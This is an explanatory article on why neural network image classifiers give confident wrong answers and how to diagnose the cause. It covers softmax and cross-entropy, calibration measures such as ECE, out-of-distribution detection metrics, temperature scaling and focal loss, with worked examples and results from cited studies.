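# Why neural network classifiers give confident wrong answers, and how to tell the causes apart

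## What a classifier's confidence is and how it can mislead

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier might sort photographs into cats, ships and trucks, or identify handwritten digits. Most image classifiers in use are neural networks, which perform simple arithmetic in successive layers. Training sets the coefficients in that arithmetic, called weights, using thousands or millions of labelled examples. The network outputs a probability along with the class, and engineers commonly treat that probability as the network's confidence. They may let the software act alone when confidence is high and send the case to a person when it is low.

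A classifier's confidence is often high when its answer is wrong, and sometimes even when no answer could be right because the image shows none of the classes it can choose from. Researchers have proposed several explanations that place the fault in different parts of the network, but all of them involve a short calculation at its end.

### From an image to a probability

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a typical small classifier. Its inputs come from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Each picture enters as 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The layers transform these numbers step by step until 512 remain, the final-layer features. Roughly speaking, a feature is large when the picture contains some pattern that helped to tell the classes apart during training. The last layer then computes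 ten raw scores, the logits, one per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the list of features, wₖ is the list of 512 weights for class k, and bₖ is a constant. This step uses only 5,130 of the network's 11.2 million adjustable numbers, and nearly all the rest are used to produce the features. Larger classifiers end with the same step. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives the same formula for networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much bigger benchmark.

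Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The largest of them is the softmax confidence. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, and then double the logits:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
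|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponentials | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Doubled logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Exponentials | 54.60 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Doubling the scores raises class A's probability from 0.67 to 0.87 for the same image, though class A wins both times. Doubling every weight and constant in the classifier's last layer would have this effect, leaving its answers unchanged but making it more confident in them. Two classifiers can therefore give the same answer on every image, and so have the same accuracy, while one is far more confident.

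The exponential also turns modest leads into lopsided odds. A lead of 1 over a rival class gives odds of 2.7 to 1, a lead of 5 gives about 148 to 1, and a lead of 10 gives about 22,000 to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many high-confidence predictions to this rapid growth. Real classifiers usually have large leads. In *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing the copying of classifiers, the median top probability on CIFAR-10 is above 0.99999, which requires a lead of at least 11.5 over every other class. Close calls like the first row of the table are less common. On three benchmarks, between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs had a lead of less than 1.

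### What training rewards

Training needs a measure of how bad each output is, and for classifiers the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. When each label names a single correct class, the loss is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that class:

loss = −log p(correct class)

The loss on a training example is 0 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the examples to lower the average loss.

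In the table, the original logits give a loss of 0.41 if class A is correct and 1.41 if class B is. Doubling the logits changes these losses to 0.14 and 2.14. Larger logits lower the loss on images that the network classifies correctly and raise it on images that it gets wrong. If the network misclassifies a fair share of the training images, the added loss on those images limits how large the logits grow.

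In theory, training with cross-entropy should produce trustworthy probabilities. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), describes cross-entropy as a proper scoring rule, a measure whose average is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. This guarantee applies to the average over everything the data source could produce, but a training set is a finite sample. A large network can classify nearly all of that sample correctly, and then the penalty on large logits mostly disappears. The guarantee also doesn't cover images from any other source.

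### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

A classifier's confidence should be low when an input fits more than one class (class ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty) or when the training data gives no basis for classifying it (lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty). *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A pen stroke somewhere between a 1 and a 7 fits both classes, so the network should split the probability between them. A photograph of a shoe fits no digit, and nothing in the training data indicates what the output should be.

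Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, distinguish lack of knowledge from class ambiguity by whether more data would reduce it. Lack of knowledge about an input shrinks once similar inputs join the training set, but class ambiguity remains. For example, after seeing ten thousand more strokes between a 1 and a 7, people would still disagree about the next one. They add that class ambiguity is only meaningful for inputs of the kind the training data contain. A certain squiggle turns out to be a 7 with some frequency, but no such frequency is defined for a shoe.

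A classifier can also lack knowledge about the classes it was trained on. Valdenegro-Toro imagines one trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would fix this. Most of the research, however, concerns inputs from a different source than the training data. These inputs are unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD), while inputs from the same source are familiar (in-distribution).

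The softmax can represent ambiguity between classes, with about 0.5 on the 1 and 0.5 on the 7, but it can't represent that the shoe belongs to no class. It divides each exponential by their total, so the ten probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. This rests on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, that the listed classes are the only ones that exist. Suppose the shoe produced very low logits for every digit, say −98, −99 and −100 for the top three where a clear digit would give 2, 1 and 0, with the other seven also lower by 100. The probabilities would be exactly the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the output would lose the only sign that no digit fits.

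The least confident output a digit classifier can give is 10% for each digit, which requires all ten logits to be equal. A network trained only on digits gets no examples that teach it to give this output for a shoe. Even if it did give this output, a user could not tell the shoe from a smudge that might be any of the ten digits, because 10% each is also the correct output for the smudge. Some classifiers instead compute an independent probability for each class, so the probabilities need not sum to one. This is useful when several classes can be correct at once, as with a photograph of a dog on a boat. Such a network can give every class a low probability, but training only on digits still does not teach it when to do so.

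Trained classifiers tend to give unfamiliar inputs lower softmax confidence than familiar ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input looks more uncertain than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%, and Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence scored 75% to 99% across datasets and network designs. So the layers before the softmax must help separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, even though nobody trained them to. Warnings against reading softmax outputs as confidence are still common. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists examples from research papers, conference talks and blog posts, including Tucker Kirven's remark that "just adding a softmax activation does not magically turn outputs into probabilities". This is fair as a statement about the softmax formula but too strong as a prediction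 about trained networks, whose failures need a more specific explanation than the formula.

### Three ways to fail

One failure, overconfidence, concerns only familiar data. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is overconfident on a set of images if its average confidence on them is higher than its accuracy. Pearce and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe softmax probabilities as generally overconfident in this sense.

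Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes confident errors. If it gives a thousand answers at 90% confidence, about a hundred of them should be wrong, each with 90% confidence. High confidence on wrong answers is therefore not enough to show miscalibration. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small digit classifier that misread 1.69% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 86% on those it misread, but that average alone doesn't show that the classifier was miscalibrated. Detecting miscalibration requires comparing confidence with accuracy across all answers, both right and wrong.

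Confidence can also mislead when the images change but the classes stay the same, so that each image still has a right answer. This happens when a camera goes out of focus, or when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given drawings of dogs. Accuracy usually drops on such images, and confidence should drop with it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of methods under such shifts. Valdenegro-Toro reproduced the experiment with test images corrupted at five levels of severity. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew with the severity of the corruption for every method he tried, including ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks and held up best.

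Good calibration on familiar images is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on altered ones. Yet *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) observes that the field had mostly tested new calibration methods on data from the same source as the training set. According to the literature review in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), larger models and larger pretraining datasets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted images.

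When an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier was trained on, every answer is wrong, so there is no accuracy for the confidence to match. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed their digit classifier images that contained no digits, and its average confidence was 91% on random Gaussian noise, 92% on printed letters and 87% on shrunken black-and-white photographs. All three averages were higher than its average of 86% on real digits it misclassified. Its confidence on correctly classified digits was usually higher still, so a confidence threshold catches many of these inputs.

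A confidence threshold does not catch every unfamiliar input. Valdenegro-Toro showed pictures of clothing to a digit classifier and measured an AUROC of 0.97, close to perfect, but the classifier was still very confident about some garments. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used search algorithms to build images that people cannot recognise but that networks label as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, such as white static labelled as a lion. Their result shows that such images exist and are easy to make, but does not measure how often a camera would produce one. The unoptimised noise in the earlier experiment is a better guide to that.

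### The candidate causes

Training may keep enlarging the logits after the network's answers are already right, which makes its confidence exceed its accuracy. In softmax extrapolation, the softmax gives high confidence to an input whose features lie far from any boundary between classes, even though they also lie outside the clusters that the training images form. An unfamiliar image may also produce large logits because it happens to contain strokes or textures that the learned features respond to. Feature overlap, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse, occurs when the network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same region of final-layer features, so no calculation on those features can separate them. Class ambiguity in the training data legitimately gives some familiar images low confidence, so low confidence no longer distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar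 ones. Under saturation, confidence is so close to 1 that the computer can no longer use it to rank inputs.

We have no reason to expect one of these to explain all three failures. Calibration on familiar data doesn't test unfamiliar inputs, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on digits and still map shoes onto the features of an 8. Conversely, doubling all the logits can ruin calibration, but with two classes it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence unless the confidences saturate, so it can't explain why a classifier is more confident about a shoe than a digit.

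Experiments on detecting the failures support the same conclusion. Gogulapati tried to detect the classifier's errors on familiar pictures by measuring how far an image's features lay from the centre of the predicted class. The AUROC was 0.82, against 0.92 for softmax confidence. On unfamiliar inputs, a feature-based score did better than a softmax-based one. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on the same ten classes and tested them on photographs of house numbers. A score based on how rare an image's features were had an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.944 for the entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread. The two studies used different networks and feature scores, so the comparison is only suggestive.

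Shin and Kim report the same pattern more broadly, finding that methods designed to flag unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than softmax confidence at catching errors on known classes. They regard a confident mistake about a known class as structurally different from an anomalous input. Pearce and colleagues measured several of the causes above on unfamiliar images, and they say their results do not apply to calibration or to images deliberately altered to fool the network.

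## Establishing what kind of confidence failure a classifier has

Each of the three failures needs its own test images: familiar images held out of training, altered images whose labels still apply, and images that belong to none of the classes. The measurements use only the classifier's outputs, so an engineer can make them all before examining the network's internals.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

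A reliability diagram shows a classifier's accuracy at each level of confidence. To draw one, you sort held-out images into bins by softmax confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the classifier is overconfident in that bin, and a point above it means underconfidence. Valdenegro-Toro draws the distribution of confidences above one such diagram, which is useful because a bin with six images can land far from the diagonal by chance.

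Suppose a classifier labels 100 held-out images and gives only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Images | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

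Here n_b is the number of images in bin b and n is the total. The example gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The gap in the top bin is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of those 60 answers had a 95% chance of being right, nine or more would be wrong about 0.3% of the time.

The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the error. If the classifier had given the same 60 images a confidence of 0.75, the ECE would still be 0.06, but the classifier would be underconfident. Errors in opposite directions also add up instead of cancelling. If the 60 images kept their original confidence but 34 of the 40 images at 0.70 were right, the second bin would be underconfident by 0.15 and contribute another 0.06. The ECE would then be 0.12, even though average confidence and average accuracy would both be 0.85.

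The ECE also depends on the bins. Putting all 100 images from this last case into one bin changes the ECE from 0.12 to 0. Narrow bins can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few images and its accuracy is noisy. With ten images in a bin at 0.9 confidence, a perfectly calibrated classifier gets exactly nine right only 39% of the time. The average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.07, which is more than the real miscalibration in the first example.

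In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) replace the bins with a small prediction model that estimates how often the classifier is right, given its output. They split the test set into five parts, fit the model on four, and use it to mark each confidence in the fifth as too high or too low. They repeat this until every part has been marked. To estimate overconfidence, they add up confidence minus outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) over the predictions marked too high, then divide by the total number of predictions. They estimate underconfidence the same way from the predictions marked too low, using outcome minus confidence.

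If the model marks 0.95 as too high in the first example, each of the 51 right answers contributes −0.05 and each of the nine wrong ones contributes 0.95. These add up to 6, or 0.06 per image, all of it overconfidence. The true overconfidence and underconfidence always add up to the whole calibration error. This definition is for two classes. With more classes, it applies to the top class against all the others.

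The outcomes come from data that the small model did not see, so a wrong mark lowers the estimate on average, and noise doesn't inflate it the way it inflates the ECE. The method was tested on 176 two-class classifiers with simulated labels, for which the true error was known. The usual ECE with fifteen equal-width bins was too high in 88% of trials, compared with 27% for the new estimator. Binned ECE was still better at ranking the classifiers by calibration, because inflation shared by all of them doesn't change the order. The classifiers used tabular data, so the percentages may differ for images.

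All these measures treat each example's label as the only correct answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes ambiguous labels as a neglected source of calibration error. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez found no simple relation between the confidence of language classifiers and disagreement among human annotators.

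### Ranking inputs by confidence

A confidence threshold is useful only if confidence ranks the inputs correctly. AUROC measures this ranking over all possible thresholds. Suppose four familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.97, 0.70 and 0.50. Of the twelve possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image has the higher confidence in eight, so the AUROC is 8/12, or about 67%. A tie would count as half a pair.

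FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. A score that carries no information about familiarity has an FPR@95 of 95%. Because the least confident familiar images determine the threshold, a classifier that is unsure about even a modest number of familiar images needs a low threshold, which accepts more unfamiliar images.

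AUROC can also compare right answers with wrong ones on familiar images, so any report of an AUROC value should state which two groups it compares. The next table uses AUROC this way for four imaginary classifiers, each right on 79 of 100 images. The ECE values use fifteen bins of equal width.

| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60 images and 0.70 on 40, as above | 0.06 | 61% |
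| The same, with 0.95 corrected to 0.85 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.79 on every image | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones | 0.20 | 100% |

The third classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its errors. The fourth is badly calibrated, but a confidence threshold of 0.985 would catch every mistake. Correcting the first classifier's confidence removes its calibration error but doesn't make its mistakes easier to find.

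In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use the constant prediction to argue against judging corrections by calibration error alone. Their benchmark uses nearly 2,000 experiments to compare methods for adjusting a trained classifier's probabilities. Methods that replace probabilities with bin averages did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. This score penalises both miscalibration and a failure to tell the classes apart.

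Even the two uses of AUROC can rank the same models differently. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, once with ordinary cross-entropy training and once with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as unfamiliar, but it made softmax confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar pictures. They recommend two scores with separate thresholds, one to reject unfamiliar inputs and another to reject doubtful answers.

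Networks with the same design can also differ in how well their confidence ranks their errors. Shin and Kim compared two versions of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The versions differed only in their final training, yet softmax confidence ranked errors better in one than in the other.

### Correcting confidence with one number

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

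pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With the network's weights fixed, an engineer chooses T to minimise a loss, usually cross-entropy, on held-out images, and then measures calibration on a different set. Changing T, like doubling the logits, never changes the chosen class, so accuracy stays the same.

The order of the inputs can change, however, if there are three or more classes. Take one image with logits 8, 6 and 0, and another with logits 3, 0 and 0:

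| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits 8, 6, 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Logits 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

At T = 1, the second image has the higher confidence because its nearest rival class is further behind. At T = 2, the first image has the higher confidence because the higher temperature gives more weight to distant rivals, and the second image has two rivals at a moderate distance. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC and FPR@95, so both need to be measured again afterwards.

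A single temperature also can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. Suppose the classifier in the first example has two classes. A temperature of about 1.7 lowers the 0.95 predictions to match their accuracy of 0.85, but it also lowers the already calibrated 0.70 predictions to 0.62. The ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.03, and the remaining error is underconfidence.

More flexible methods can do better than a single temperature. In *CalArena*'s 20 experiments on image classifiers with three or more classes, the unadjusted probabilities beat fewer than a fifth of the correction methods on average. The best method, structured matrix scaling, beat nearly 95% of its competitors. It lets each corrected logit depend on all the original logits, with penalties that keep the corrections small when data are scarce. Matrix scaling without suitable penalties fitted noise and was barely better than a single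 temperature.

### Are current networks overconfident?

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that the image classifiers of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident, and linked this to the models' design and training. Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small filters that ResNet slides across an image.

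Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six trained ImageNet classifiers. The three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were more accurate than the older three and had larger calibration errors, but in the direction of underconfidence. They give these figures for ConvNeXt and an older Vision Transformer:

| | ConvNeXt | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 81.8% |
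| ECE | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.016 | 0.021 |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. A correction using a single number removed most of this error and left ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated than the older network. A large ECE can be easy to fix when a model is underconfident in every bin or overconfident in every bin.

The correction was less reliable on altered images. Hekler and colleagues tested the networks on 19 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The older networks' ECE rose with severity. The newer networks became less accurate, but their ECE fell. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which narrows the gap between them in an underconfident network, where accuracy is higher than confidence.

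Temperature scaling can then do harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean photographs, and blur reduces these to 71% and 69%. Its underconfidence shrinks from 9 points to 2. If temperature scaling had first raised its confidence on clean photographs to 86%, and blur again lowered confidence by 8 points, the classifier would have 78% confidence and 71% accuracy on blurred photographs, making it overconfident by 7 points. Something similar happened to EVA. Compared with no correction, a temperature fitted on clean images raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth.

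Results were similar on uncorrupted photographs from new sources. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample collected by the original procedure, the newer networks' uncorrected ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling and the other corrections improved ConvNeXt's calibration on this sample but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. They worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. These results are a reason to test a temperature on altered images, but not to prefer the older networks, because the corrected newer networks still had lower ECE than the corrected older ones, even under severe shifts.

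The pattern changed again when the same study fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The datasets ranged from 780 to more than 109,000 images. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, BEiT and the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most dependable corrections. They helped about as much on skin lesions as on everyday photographs, and less on the other three datasets.

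On corrupted skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Those designs alone therefore don't explain the improvement under corruption seen on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues suggest that it came from pretraining on huge collections of similar photographs, but this is a conjecture because they did not vary pretraining, design and training method separately.

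Later studies don't restore a general rule. *ADS-C* reports a median confidence of 0.9996 for a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 200 classes, and calls well-trained networks systematically overconfident. Some networks do still have very high confidence, but a high median doesn't establish overconfidence, because a calibrated classifier with 85% accuracy could have the same median if half its images were easy. Outside image classification, *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?* found that five recent forecasting models were neither systematically overconfident nor underconfident. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) compared networks for satellite and aerial images. Networks that were nearly indistinguishable on clean data lost both accuracy and calibration under simulated changes in conditions, and their ranking changed.

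The 2017 finding therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a particular network today is overconfident. An engineer who assumes that a network like ConvNeXt is overconfident and raises its temperature will make its calibration worse.

### How often classifiers accept unfamiliar images

Better calibration has not solved the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured FPR@95 for 14 networks with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data. They used three unfamiliar sets: ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside those classes, Textures, which contains surfaces and patterns, and iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals. Softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. These are the results for four of the networks:

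| FPR@95, softmax confidence | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% | 62.7% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 48.0% | 44.8% |

The last network is a very large Vision Transformer pretrained on images from across the internet. It was the best of the 14 on all three sets but still accepted about half of the unfamiliar images. Other scores computed from the logits, such as the largest logit or the entropy of the probabilities, also had average false acceptance rates above 60%. Whether they did better than softmax confidence depended on the images. For ResNet-50, using the largest logit instead of softmax confidence reduced false acceptances on Textures from 66.2% to 54.4% but raised them on ImageNet-OOD from 77.4% to 80.4%.

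An image can be accepted at this threshold without a confidence near 1. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have one label, and the networks are less confident about them, which lowers the threshold. Some of the 66.5% may therefore be unfamiliar images with middling confidence. But ResNet-50 was often very confident on striped patterns from Textures, where every logit-based score did about as well as guessing.

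The choice of unfamiliar data also matters. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar text and accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a different collection, so it was no better than guessing at rejecting unfamiliar pairs. But that collection uses the same three labels, so the classifier could have answered many of those pairs correctly. Accepting them is an error only if the aim is to detect a change of source.

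FPR@95 also doesn't account for how common unfamiliar inputs are. If ten of every thousand images are unfamiliar, a rate of 66.5% lets through about seven of them. A classifier with 80% accuracy would misclassify about 198 of the 990 familiar images, though a threshold would stop some of these. In such a system, ranking errors below correct answers on familiar images may deserve attention first.

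### A procedure for diagnosis

1. **Measure calibration on held-out familiar images.** Draw the reliability diagram and estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately. If overconfidence dominates, test whether training has inflated the logits. If underconfidence dominates, inflated logits are not the problem, and a temperature below 1 may be enough. If both are large, try a more flexible correction.

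2. **Repeat the measurement on altered images that keep their labels,** with and without the correction. A gap that appears only here points to a change in the data, and a temperature fitted on clean images may widen it.

3. **Compute the AUROC for right against wrong answers on familiar images.** If it is low while calibration is good, rescaling is unlikely to help much. Check whether the doubtful images fit more than one class or come from classes with few training examples.

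4. **Compute AUROC and FPR@95 on images that fit none of the classes,** and compare the two distributions of confidence. If many confidences round to exactly 1, rank the inputs by the logarithm of the probability that remains for the other classes, computed directly from the logits. This removes ties caused by saturation.

5. **If unfamiliar images still pass, find out which side is responsible.** When the threshold is low because familiar images have low confidence, test for class ambiguity. When the unfamiliar images have high confidence, examine their final-layer features. Features far from the training clusters suggest softmax extrapolation, and features inside those clusters suggest overlap. The size of the logits shows how strongly the image activates what the network has learned.

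## Checking whether training has inflated the confidence

If a classifier is overconfident on held-out images, the first thing to check is the size of its logits, because ordinary training keeps enlarging them after accuracy stops improving.

### Why the loss favours larger logits

Write the logits for one training image as s·u, where u is a fixed list of scores, one per class, and s is a positive number that sets their overall size. If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

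loss(s) = −s·u_y + log Σⱼ exp(s·uⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to s is

d loss / ds = −Σⱼ pⱼ (u_y − uⱼ)

where pⱼ is the softmax probability of class j. If the correct class has the highest score, the difference u_y − uⱼ is positive for every other class, and so is every probability. The derivative is therefore negative at every finite s, so a larger scale always lowers the loss on an image that the network already gets right. On an image that it gets wrong, the wrong leader dominates the sum once s is large. The derivative then turns positive, and a larger scale raises the loss.

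Take two classes, and suppose the predicted class leads by exactly 1 in u on every image. The network is right on all its training images and on 90% of test images. At scale s its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) on every image:

| Scale s | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

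The test loss is lowest at s = ln 9 (about 2.2), where confidence equals accuracy. The training loss has no such minimum. At s = 5 the network is 99.3% confident but still 90% accurate, and all of the rise in test loss comes from the 10% of test images it gets wrong.

Growth in s improves calibration up to s = 2.2, because the network starts out underconfident. Growth harms calibration only when confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy, a point *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes about theorems in which the leads keep growing after training error reaches zero. The growth also slows, because the slope of the training loss is roughly e⁻ˢ. If training adjusted only s, in small steps proportional to the slope, each further unit of s would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

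The network can be overconfident even if it misclassifies some of its training images. If it classified 95% of them correctly, the training loss would be lowest at s = ln 19, about 2.9, where confidence is 95%, still five points above the test accuracy. In this simple model, training matches confidence to accuracy on the training images, so the overconfidence equals the gap between training and test accuracy.

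### Signs of inflation in real networks

The best-known evidence comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%. To find out what had changed between the two generations, they varied one ingredient at a time:

| Ingredient | Network | Effect on calibration |
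|---|---|---|
| Depth | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | ECE grew substantially with more layers |
| Width | 14-layer ResNet | ECE grew substantially with more filters |
| Batch normalisation, which standardises activations inside the network | 6-layer convolutional network | Worse with it, though accuracy improved slightly |
| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | 110-layer ResNet | Better with more of it, well past the setting with the best accuracy |

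The weight-decay result fits the derivation most directly, since the penalty opposes weight growth. Depth and width fit too, because a larger network can classify more of its training set correctly. Batch normalisation is harder to explain this way. Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, and the role of size is less clear in newer networks. Among these, Minderer and colleagues found that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration, and pointed to architecture as a major factor.

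The 2017 paper also reports how test loss and test error changed while a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Both dropped when the step size was cut at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Over the rest of the run, the error fell from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose because the network was getting worse at assigning probabilities.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured the loss separately on the test images it got right and those it got wrong. After epoch 150 the average test loss rose, and the wrong answers accounted for all of the rise, as in the two-class example. Loss on the right answers kept falling. The softmax probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, and the ECE rose over the same period.

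### Training with a different loss

If the reward for larger logits causes the problem, weakening the reward should reduce it. Focal loss does this by multiplying the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a number the engineer chooses. With γ = 3, the gradient from an image on the last layer's weights is about 1.3 times as large as under cross-entropy when p = 0.1, 0.38 times as large when p = 0.5, and 0.004 times as large when p = 0.9. Larger logits still lower the loss on a correctly classified image, but by very little once p is high.

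Mukhoti and colleagues tracked the size of the last layer's weights in four networks. The network trained with cross-entropy began with smaller weights than the three trained with focal loss, and overtook them between epochs 150 and 250, when its calibration was deteriorating. They then compared cross-entropy with a version of focal loss that uses γ = 5 for images with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest. T is the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation images:

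| Network and data | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal loss | T, cross-entropy | T, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 4.50% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.35% | 1.55% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 1.76% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Tree-LSTM, film reviews | 7.37% | 9.19% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Test error on CIFAR-100 was almost the same, 23.3% against 23.2%. Focal loss can overcorrect, however. The film-review classifier's best temperature fell below 1, which means that focal loss left it underconfident. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so even unlimited data would not guarantee correct probabilities.

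Squared-error training removes the incentive to keep increasing the logits, because it sets a finite target for each output and penalises overshooting. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that logit norms (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) are about 15 times larger after cross-entropy training than after squared-error training. The paper presents the link between logit size and the quality of confidence scores as an empirical pattern and does not confirm a causal mechanism.

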